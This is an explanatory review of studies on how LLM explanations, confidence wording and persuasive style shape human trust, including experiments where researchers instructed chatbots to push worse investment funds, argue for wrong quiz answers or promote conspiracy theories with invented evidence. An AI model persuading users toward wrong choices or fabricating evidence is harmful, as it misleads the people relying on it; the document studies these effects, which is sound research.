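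The researchers then asked the model to explain its answer, without telling it how sure to sound. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 of these explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's confidence in two ways. The first is calibration error. They sorted the estimates into bands and found the gap in each band between the average estimate and the share of answers that were actually right. Then they averaged the gaps, counting each band in proportion to its size:

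calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose someone thinks each of 60 answers is about 90% likely to be right and each of another 40 is about 50% likely. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second are right, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. The "calibration gap" is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's.

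The second measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The "discrimination gap" is the difference between the model's AUC and people's.

| | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
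|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

People reading the explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence separated them fairly well. The gap between readers and models was about as wide for GPT-4o mini as for the two older models.

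The calibration gap is less clear-cut. It was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy, but small for GPT-4o mini. The choice of questions probably also made people look more credulous. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the experiment had a much larger share of doubtful answers than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a larger sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment, so someone who correctly expected a chatbot to get most trivia right would have seemed overconfident.

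### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in those with long explanations. But longer explanations did not help them tell which answers were right. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the analysis found moderate evidence of no real difference.

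Longer explanations increase acceptance of AI advice only up to a point. *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2025) varied the length of Japanese explanations for an AI's route recommendations. People accepted the recommendations more often with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but going beyond 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words, made no further difference. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' results, because their short explanations were below this threshold and their long ones above it. In Maehigashi and Yamada's study, length affected acceptance but not trust ratings.

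In a small study with GPT-5, people caught the most errors when answers were of medium length. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people to judge the model's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. The researchers had planted errors in seven answers by changing the conclusion but not the reasoning. They estimated that people caught 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. The margins of error were wide. Each question also had an answer of only one length, so with seven wrong answers split across three lengths, the errors in the medium-length answers may have been easier to catch.

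### Why length works as a cue

Steyvers and colleagues think people were reading shallowly and using length as a shortcut. Psychologists have long reported a similar effect with human writers. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) notes that, in classic research on persuasion, longer and more elaborate messages can persuade people who do not examine the arguments closely. Kim and colleagues add that people rely on surface features such as fluency when they lack the time or knowledge to do otherwise.

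This shortcut can be reasonable. Suppose a friend gives a long explanation for 80% of their right answers but only 40% of their wrong ones, because they have less to say when they don't know. If you initially think an answer has a 50% chance of being right, a long explanation should raise that to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. If the friend gives long explanations just as often when wrong, it should stay at 50%.

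In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, an explanation's length was unrelated to whether the answer was right, because the researchers set the length by prompt. Participants had no way of knowing that. Relying on length would have made sense with many human advisers, but it is probably less sensible with an LLM, which can write a hundred fluent words about almost anything. Training may make this worse, because developers train LLMs partly on people's choices between responses, and people tend to prefer detailed ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this trains models to write explanations that are more convincing than they should be, even when nobody has asked for persuasive wording.

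A better reason to value a long explanation is that it gives the reader more to check. Theta's claim about Brazil was easy to disprove only because the explanation included the two populations. That explanation is more useful than a bare "yes" to a reader who does the division, but worse than no explanation for a reader who only notices that it contains statistics.

### Saying "I am not sure"

LLMs do not hedge much unless told to. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) notes that the default responses generated for its experiment lacked words such as "might" and "possibly".

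Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. The wording strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lower for "somewhat sure" than for "sure", and lowest for "not sure", with all three models. However, the content of the explanations changed too. When prompted to sound unsure about a physics question, GPT-3.5 also gave reasons for doubt, such as that two carts stuck together might be moving in different directions. In one short version, it called a different option correct. Some readers may have been less confident because of the faulty physics.

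Park and colleagues changed individual words instead, using "might" and "perhaps" in some explanations and "clearly" or "without doubt" in others. People were less likely to notice errors in the reasoning when the tone was confident than when it was neutral. Someone with a 50% chance of reporting an error in a neutral explanation would have had about a 38% chance with a confident one. But tone did not change how much people agreed with the AI's verdict or how much they said they trusted it.

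The difference from Steyvers and colleagues' results may be due to the task. Participants who cannot answer a physics question have little besides the explanation to judge by, so "I am not sure" is useful to them. Most people already have a view on a moral question, and an adverb is unlikely to change it. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), where 68 people checked factual claims, wording that expressed certainty did raise both trust and confidence in the decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also found a small effect. Among people who saw no explanation, confidence averaged 5.88 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low.

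### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If readers respond to "I am not sure", a chatbot could use the phrase only when the model's confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of doing this using existing data from the second experiment, where each answer had received one of the three phrases regardless of the model's confidence. They kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match that confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, and "sure" when it was above 75%.

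| | Calibration error, default wording | Calibration error, matched wording | AUC, default wording | AUC, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Matched wording closed more than half of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5 and about half for GPT-4o mini. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still better than 0.589. In another experiment, 81 people read default explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less sure, and the results were similar.

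Even so, participants did not answer more questions correctly. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also chose their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does not help much unless you can find a better one, and the experiment did not allow participants to look up the answer or ask an expert.

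Matching also requires a good measure of the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues used the model's internal probabilities, which developers of the leading commercial models often hide. An alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several ways of measuring confidence on multiple-choice questions. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, hedges in ordinary language did worse, and confidence stated as a number did worst.

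Newer models vary a good deal in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. Two did better than the human tester, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly more confident when it was right. Several others did worse than a random guesser who admits to guessing. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six models the unusual task of spotting a teenager's writing. The correlation between stated confidence and being right was only 0.12 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and about zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was negative for three of the others, including GPT-4o, which means they tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

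Better methods of measuring a model's confidence would help only up to a point. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) reviewed attempts to use a model's confidence to separate right from wrong answers to realistic factual questions, and found AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were already in that range. So even a reader who interpreted every hedge correctly would accept some confident errors.

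Readers also differ in how they interpret hedges. Terranova and colleagues asked ten people in each of seven languages how confident various phrases made an AI sound, and discarded the ratings of six who failed attention checks. Compared with readers of the other languages, Japanese readers rated the most confident phrases as less confident, and Italian and Hindi readers rated the least confident phrases as more confident. A chatbot with hedges suited to English readers could therefore sound more confident than intended in Italian.

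## Persuasive wording compared with plain wording

The experiments so far give little evidence that a chatbot wins more readers over by arguing hard for its answer, even if sounding unsure makes them less confident. Adding an explanation to a recommendation often makes people follow it more, including when it is wrong. Researchers have not detected any further effect on people's decisions from making the explanation more persuasive, though few have looked for one.

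An adviser can make advice more convincing by giving a reason where there was none, replacing a poor reason with a good one, or putting the same reason in more persuasive words. An LLM told to be persuasive may well do all three at once, and then nobody can tell which of them changed people's minds.

### Neutral, persuasive and overblown explanations

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of the same predictions at three levels of persuasiveness. The 320 online participants read short descriptions of people from two public datasets. Half predicted whether a secondary-school student had passed a course, using details such as study time and absences. The other half predicted whether someone in US census data earned more than about $108,000 a year in today's money. Everyone made 20 predictions with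 advice from GPT-4o and learned the right answer after each one.

A quarter of the participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction, such as "Pass". The rest also saw an explanation. The researchers varied the explanation's style by changing only the last instruction in the prompt.

| Explanation | What the prompt asked for | What GPT-4o wrote about one student |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | An explanation | The student is "well-positioned to pass the class" |
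| Mildly persuasive | A brief explanation in a persuasive style | The student is "poised for success in their current class" |
| Extremely persuasive | An explanation in the style of "propaganda and logical fallacies" | Any other view would be "a baseless attack" on the student's potential |

The researchers kept only cases in which GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three prompts, so the recommendation stayed fixed. The explanations were also similar in average length, which matters because longer explanations make readers more confident.

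In an experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people followed GPT-4o significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. A mildly persuasive explanation increased reliance about four-fifths as much, just short of statistical significance. Reliance was lower still with an extremely persuasive one. The researchers had expected people to follow the AI more as the explanations became more persuasive, and to become less accurate as a result, but neither happened.

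Persuasive wording may still have an effect despite this result. A rough calculation from the reported test statistics suggests that mild persuasion could have increased the effect of a neutral explanation by half or removed most of it. An experiment would need several times as many participants to settle the matter.

The researchers then analysed right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed GPT-4o more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations narrowed that gap, because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, more of the extra reliance was on right answers, but that difference could have been due to chance. The two experiments give no good reason to think that explanations increase reliance mainly on right advice or mainly on wrong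 advice.

There is also weak evidence that persuasive wording may have a drawback. About 23% of participants who read either kind of persuasive explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 31% of those who read a neutral explanation or none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Participants also took longest to answer when given the extreme explanations. However, the timer started when the last word appeared, and words appeared at an average of about 16 a second, much faster than people read. The delay may only reflect the time needed to read florid prose, such as GPT-4o's description of a woman "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

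### Why accuracy did not change

Participants were about equally accurate in all four conditions. That may sound reassuring, but the experiment could hardly have come out otherwise.

GPT-4o was right on 67% to 69% of the student cases and 72% to 76% of the census cases, so about 70% is a fair round figure. Suppose an explanation makes people follow every kind of prediction 5 percentage points more often. By the formula *d*(2*a* − 1), their accuracy rises by

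5 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 2 points

In each condition, 80 people answered 20 questions each. With samples of that size, chance alone can easily produce a 3-point difference between two conditions, so the researchers would probably have missed a 2-point gain.

The gain is smaller still if the extra reliance is mostly on wrong predictions. Suppose people follow right predictions 3 points more often and wrong ones 7 points more often. The change in accuracy is then

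0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0

These people rely on the AI more and are worse at telling its good predictions from its bad ones, yet their scores are the same as before. Their scores would fall only if the AI were less accurate. If it were right half the time, the same change in behaviour would lower their scores by 2 points.

### Whether the extreme texts were a fair test

The experiment is weak evidence that people see through persuasive language, because a prompt that asks for propaganda and logical fallacies is a poor way to get skilled persuasion. A skilled persuader would not call disagreement a baseless attack, for example. Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the condition did not test persuasiveness alone. If the prose was more vivid but the logic was worse, the two effects could have cancelled out.

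This objection is largely right. The extreme condition is mainly evidence against overblown language. The mildly persuasive condition is a better test because its prompt did not ask for bad arguments, and it did not raise reliance above the neutral level either. But its texts were not very different from the neutral ones, which already listed everything in the student's favour. GPT-4o's ordinary explanation was already a one-sided argument for its own prediction, so asking for a persuasive style may have added little.

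Skilled persuasion may also sound more like expert advice than advertising. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), the 205 participants trusted explanations of wrong answers nearly as much as those of right ones, and they trusted a neutral, expert-like tone more than an emotional one.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, came closer to changing the wording and nothing else. They wrote advice for eight personal-finance scenarios, each in three versions with the same facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation:

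- AI style, which was neutral and analytical
- expert style, which was structured and based on financial principles
- online-community style, which was informal and drew on personal experience

Each of 285 people in the United States read advice on four of the scenarios. Some participants saw a label naming the source that matched the style, some saw a label naming a different source, and some saw no label. They rated each piece of advice on ten seven-point scales, including whether they would trust it and whether they would feel comfortable following it.

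Expert-style advice scored better than AI-style advice on nine of the ten scales. The difference was largest for readability (*d* = 0.47, or nearly half a standard deviation) and smaller for trust (*d* = 0.24) and willingness to follow the advice (*d* = 0.23). An effect of 0.23 means that a randomly chosen expert-style rating would be higher than a randomly chosen AI-style rating roughly 56% of the time.

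Readability alone did not make participants trust a style. They found the online-community style at least as readable as the expert style, but they trusted it no more than the AI style.

The labels mattered less than the style. Participants preferred the expert style even when no label told them where the advice came from, and correct labels added little. They rated AI-style advice higher for overall quality and for suiting the situation when it carried a human label, but the labels had no clear effect on how much they said they would trust or follow it. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a longer paper on the same participants, reports that style, label and the type of decision together explained no more than 15% of the variation in ratings of quality, trust and intended reliance.

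Sober, expert-sounding prose probably makes advice somewhat more appealing, but the experiment doesn't show whether it changes decisions, because no participant made one. Each style also combined tone, structure and framing, so the results can't show which of these people liked. The AI style may have been at a disadvantage, because an AI generated that version first and the researchers then wrote the other two by hand. Every version recommended the same thing, so the experiment didn't test whether an expert style would make people less able to spot bad advice.

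A fairer test of persuasive prose would give people the same reasons in plain and in skilfully persuasive words, make half the advice wrong, and record their choices. None of these experiments did all of that. They also tested single messages, and a chatbot may persuade better over several turns, when it can answer objections.

### Good reasons, absurd reasons and no reasons

If wording matters less than expected, people may be responding to the reasons themselves. Landes and colleagues tested this with moral advice. They distinguish being persuaded by an adviser's reasons from deferring to the adviser, and they think deferring to an LLM on moral questions is a bad habit because people who do it never work out for themselves why something is right.

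In one of their everyday dilemmas, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each option. Participants marked what they thought the person should do on a 100-point scale, from the selfish option to the generous one.

In the first study, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas. Those who got selfish advice gave answers about 13 points closer to the selfish end of the scale than those who got generous advice. Whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD made no clear difference.

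In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma before and after a session with an LLM called AdviceAI. This was GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to give either useful or useless advice. When one participant asked how to handle a group project with teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants then received advice on the dilemma that was presented as AdviceAI's but was actually one of the sensible texts from the first study.

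Participants who had seen the useless version rated AdviceAI as much less trustworthy, but its selfish advice moved answers towards the selfish option by an average of about 17.6 points in both groups. Participants seem to have judged the advice itself rather than the adviser's performance a few minutes earlier.

Participants could have been judging AdviceAI's reasons, or just checking that the advice sounded sensible. The third study was designed to distinguish between these possibilities. Its 663 participants all got selfish advice from the useful version of AdviceAI, in one of three forms. Some read the original text, which gave good reasons. Others read a bare recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which kept the length about the same. The rest read advice with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only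 $200.

| What the advice contained | Average shift in participants' answers |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | About 10 points towards the advice |
| No reasons | 7 points towards the advice |
| Absurd reasons | 7 points away from the advice |

The figure of 10 points follows from the averages that Landes and colleagues report. The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant, and they conclude that the two kinds of advice were equally persuasive. That conclusion is too strong, because the margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 4 points either way. Good reasons might have added nothing, or they might have doubled the effect of the recommendation. The study is better evidence that a recommendation can change people's answers even when it gives no reasons.

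Another experiment also suggests that reasons add little. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, gave 1,269 people advice on a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others. People accepted the advice no more readily when it came with a justification. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser, so people seem to treat moral advice this way in general, not just when it comes from chatbots.

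Landes and colleagues had not predicted that absurd reasons would push people away from the advice, so that result is less certain. If it holds up, people do read the advice, but only closely enough to reject nonsense. The researchers suggest that people check whether the advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if it does. Participants, however, were more likely to say that the advice had made them rethink their answer when it gave good reasons, even though good reasons had moved their answers only slightly further than no reasons, if at all.

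Any of this is hard to call overreliance, because the dilemmas have no agreed right answer. Moral questions may also be unusual because people already know the main considerations, such as that $300 is more than $200 or that an uncle would dislike a broken promise. Reasons may matter more when they tell readers something they did not know.

### Plausible reasons for false claims

The reasons LLMs give for wrong answers usually sound sensible, as they did in an experiment by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), reported in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. One group saw only the label,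 while the other also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), gives the size of the effects on the five-point scale:

| | False headline that the AI called true | True headline that the AI called false |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the wrong verdict alone | Belief rose by 0.71 | Belief fell by 1.72 |
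| Further effect of an explanation | Belief rose by another 0.32 | Belief fell by another 0.72 |

Explanations clearly made the wrong verdicts more convincing, but about 70% of the combined effect of verdict and explanation came from the verdict itself, for both true and false headlines. As with the moral advice, people's judgments shifted substantially even without an explanation.

Danry and colleagues' best-known claim is that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. The deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Writing style probably didn't cause the difference, because the two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. The researchers suggest that the deceptive explanations may have been more novel or emotional.

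A simpler reason may be that people who are already roughly right have less room to move towards the truth than away from it. Someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can raise that rating by only 1 point after an honest explanation but can lower it by 3 after a deceptive one. If this is the reason, the result reflects people's starting ratings more than the power of deception.

The quality of the reasoning made some difference. The researchers classed an explanation as logically valid if the verdict had to be true whenever the explanation was. Many explanations fail that test. In one, GPT-3 supported a headline about a television network's plans to expand by saying it had hired Donald Trump's former campaign manager, which would not show that it planned to expand. When the AI called a false headline true, people believed it 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid, which is about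 as much as explanations had added on average. For true headlines that the AI called false, invalid reasoning had no significant effect.

People may do better when they can check an explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with reasoning questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, on which the AI was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, those who saw explanations written by experts scored 55.5%, and those who saw its answers with explanations from an LLM scored 72.5%. This last group agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, the highest rates for any kind of help in the experiment.

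This is the strongest evidence here that reasons can help people choose. Unlike someone reading an unfamiliar headline, a reader of an LSAT question has everything needed to answer it on the page and can check each step of an explanation. That difference probably doesn't fully explain the result, because participants in *Explaining Too Much?* worked on similar problems and gained nothing from a summary of the model's reasoning. Even with the LLM's explanations, participants in the more successful experiment left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

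### Careful reading and surface cues

Psychologists often interpret results like these using the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People who are willing and able to do this weigh the arguments, which is called the central route. People who lack the time, interest or knowledge take the peripheral route and rely on surface cues, such as the adviser's reputation or how expert the message sounds. Most people fall somewhere between these extremes.

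One testable prediction of the theory is that careful readers will be persuaded much more by good reasons than by bad ones, and that wording will matter little to them. Another is that wording and source will matter more than the quality of the reasons to people who are barely reading.

Some of the results fit the peripheral route well. People rated the same financial advice differently depending on its style, and moral advice influenced them even when it contained no reasons. The LSAT result looks more like the central route, since participants who read the explanations became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

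Other results are harder to explain. An adviser's reputation is a standard example of a surface cue, yet Landes and colleagues found that neither a philosopher's name nor a run of useless advice made a detectable difference to how persuasive the advice was. People who were barely reading might also have missed the sentient laptops. Marusich and colleagues' extreme explanations used a lot of forceful language, which should work as a cue if anything does, but they did not raise reliance above the neutral level.

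In the earlier version of Danry and colleagues' paper, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly less susceptible to the AI's wrong verdicts. This can still fit the theory. Reflective people should be more likely to weigh the arguments, but they must also be able to judge the message, and thinking hard about a headline helps little if they don't know the facts.

This flexibility makes the theory difficult to refute. A statistic in an explanation could persuade readers who check it, because it is evidence, or readers who don't, because it suggests expertise. To tell which happened, researchers would have to change how carefully people read, for instance by paying some participants much more for right answers. If the theory is correct, those participants should respond more to the quality of the reasons and less to the wording.

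## Chatbots that argue for a wrong choice in conversation

Chatbots seem to persuade better in conversation than with a fixed text, at least in politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved British participants' political opinions 41% further than a 200-word message from the same model. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

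Most political questions have no agreed right answer, so experiments on them can't test whether the truth is easier to argue for. Other researchers have tested this with investments, quizzes and conspiracy theories. They told a model to argue sometimes for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one, and measured how many people it persuaded.

These experiments give an idea of how much harm a chatbot could do if someone instructed it to work against its users. They don't describe what happens when people ask a chatbot for advice in everyday life, because ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to push people towards a bad choice.

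### Two funds, one of which is always worse

One option dominates another if it leaves you better off whatever happens. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed an investment with this property. Participants received 100 units of experimental money (worth 25p) in each of six periods and decided how much of it to put into an index fund each time. They then chose between two providers. Both funds tracked the same imaginary index, but they charged different fees. This is how someone investing all 100 units each time would do:

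| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Fee on each purchase | 2 units | 6 units |
| Fee on the final value | 9% | 3% |
| What is left of each 100 units, ignoring growth | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 |
| Final value if the index rises every time | 1,479 | 1,512 |
| Final value if the index falls every time | 376 | 385 |

Provider B leaves this investor 2.2% better off whatever the index does, so it is the better choice however cautious or bold the investor is. The purchase fee matters more for someone investing 40 units each time. Provider A leaves 38 × 0.91 = 34.58 of each 40 units and Provider B leaves 34 × 0.97 = 32.98, so A is better for this amount whatever the index does. The two providers are equal for someone investing about 66.7 units each time.

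Some participants chose without advice. Others had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, which had the fees and the amount they were investing. In a separate test, the model identified the better fund 99% of the time. But in the experiment, the researchers instructed it to promote a randomly chosen fund and did not tell participants. Since each fund had one lower fee, the chatbot could always make a true point in favour of either one.

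| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. If people responded the same way to a chatbot that was right more often, it would improve their choices on average as long as it promoted the better fund more than about 55% of the time.

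Participants had little reason to check the chatbot's sums, because under the experiment's fees and returns, choosing the worse fund could never cost them more than 13p. People choosing a real pension fund might be more careful, although real fees are harder to compare. There was also little conversation, as investors most often sent just one message.

Greubel and colleagues also conclude that even people who choose well on their own are vulnerable, a point Greubel repeated in a University of Bayreuth press release (2026). Among participants investing 67 units or more, for whom Provider B was better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did so when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund. But many of these people may have used a rule of thumb rather than worked out the answer, which would make it less surprising that a chatbot could change their minds. Most people in both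 groups picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which was the right choice only for the larger investors. Among those investing less, for whom Provider A was better, only 28.1% chose correctly without advice.

### A bank's interest and paid human advisers

In another version, the chatbot supposedly belonged to the investor's bank. A second participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the chatbot promoted. Investors knew about this bonus. Greubel and colleagues expected it to make investors more sceptical, but investors followed the bank's chatbot about as much as the neutral one.

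The disclosure was weak because investors didn't learn how large the bonus was or which fund would earn it. A statement like "The bank earns £2.50 if you choose Provider A" would be much more useful to someone deciding whether to believe an argument for Provider A. The experiment shows that a general warning about a conflict of interest may not help, but not whether a specific one would.

Human advisers had the same £2.50 incentive to promote a particular fund. Lay advisers swayed investors toward whichever fund they promoted, but their effect was smaller than the bank chatbot's, by 9.9 points for the better fund and 13.6 points for the worse one. People who said they worked as financial advisers came closer to matching the chatbot. When they promoted the worse fund, the difference between their effect and the chatbot's could easily have been due to chance, partly because only 200 investors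 took part in that version.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared LLMs with stronger human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. In text conversations about British policy, they moved people's views 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than an unrelated conversation did. The LLMs moved views 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

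The same researchers then had one LLM, Claude Opus 4.6, compete with professional fundraisers to raise money for Save the Children. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the LLM by 21.3p. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, by contrast, a chatbot with no side to argue had no detectable effect on giving.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

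*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz to compare truthful and deceptive persuasion directly. (Other papers cite an earlier version as Schoenegger and colleagues.) The study gave 888 people ten questions with two possible answers each. Some people took the quiz alone. The rest chatted with another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful. For each question, partners were randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer.

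People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. They got 82.4% right when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. The figures for human persuaders were 78.0% and 62.4%. Overall, people chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders.

A second experiment used the model DeepSeek v3 and a different mix of questions. DeepSeek was better than the first experiment's human persuaders at arguing for wrong answers, but not clearly better at arguing for right ones. This comparison is less reliable because the human persuaders had argued with different quiz takers.

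In both the fund and the quiz experiments, Claude, DeepSeek and the fund chatbot lowered accuracy by more when they argued for the wrong answer than they raised it when they argued for the right one. That might suggest that lies are more persuasive. But most people would have been right without advice, so there were more people to mislead than to correct. A rough calculation takes this into account by dividing each change by the number of people who could have moved in that direction:

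| Persuader | Share of wrong answers that right advice corrected | Share of right answers that wrong advice overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot, funds | 65% | 46% |
| Paid lay adviser, funds | 45% | 23% |
| Claude, quiz | 41% | 22% |
| DeepSeek, quiz | 34% | 23% |
| Paid human, quiz | 26% | 11% |

The calculation assumes that nobody moved away from the advice, which is probably not exactly true. Still, correct advice did better than wrong advice in every row, for both humans and LLMs.

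This advantage could come from what people already know. Someone who gets a trivia question right often knows the answer, while someone who gets it wrong may be guessing and have little reason to resist. It could also come from the arguments themselves, if wrong answers are harder to defend. As the quiz went on, people became less likely to choose the wrong answers Claude argued for, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, with no clear decline for right answers. This is some evidence that they noticed bad arguments. Studying people who are undecided would help separate the two explanations.

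### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75. An LLM then argued either for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

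The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the prompt allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o, also allowed to invent evidence, promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and had similar effects (up 11.9 points and down 12.9). So when people were undecided and the model could lie, it was not clearly more persuasive on average when it argued for the truth.

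Arguments for the truth did produce large changes of mind more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory lowered their belief in it by at least 40 points, while only 7% of those who heard arguments for it raised their belief by that much. But people rated the arguments for the theories slightly higher, and those arguments raised their trust in AI slightly more.

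In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A fact-checking model rated 5.9% of its claims in favour of conspiracy theories as false, down from 22.8%. Its arguments for the theories raised belief by an average of 4.6 points, less than before, while its arguments against them lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before.

Effectiveness fell partly because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. It often ended up arguing against the theory once it started listing facts. When it did argue in favour, its effect was still 64% as large as when it could lie. The comparison between experiments isn't perfect, because the people in the third were about 11 years younger on average. But that experiment randomly assigned people to hear one side or the other, so the large gap between the two sides is good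 evidence that a chatbot that has to be honest is more persuasive when it argues for the truth.

A chatbot can mislead people even when everything it says is true. For example, it might argue for a conspiracy theory by mentioning a government's real history of secrecy and leaving out the evidence against the alleged plot. GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment, even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

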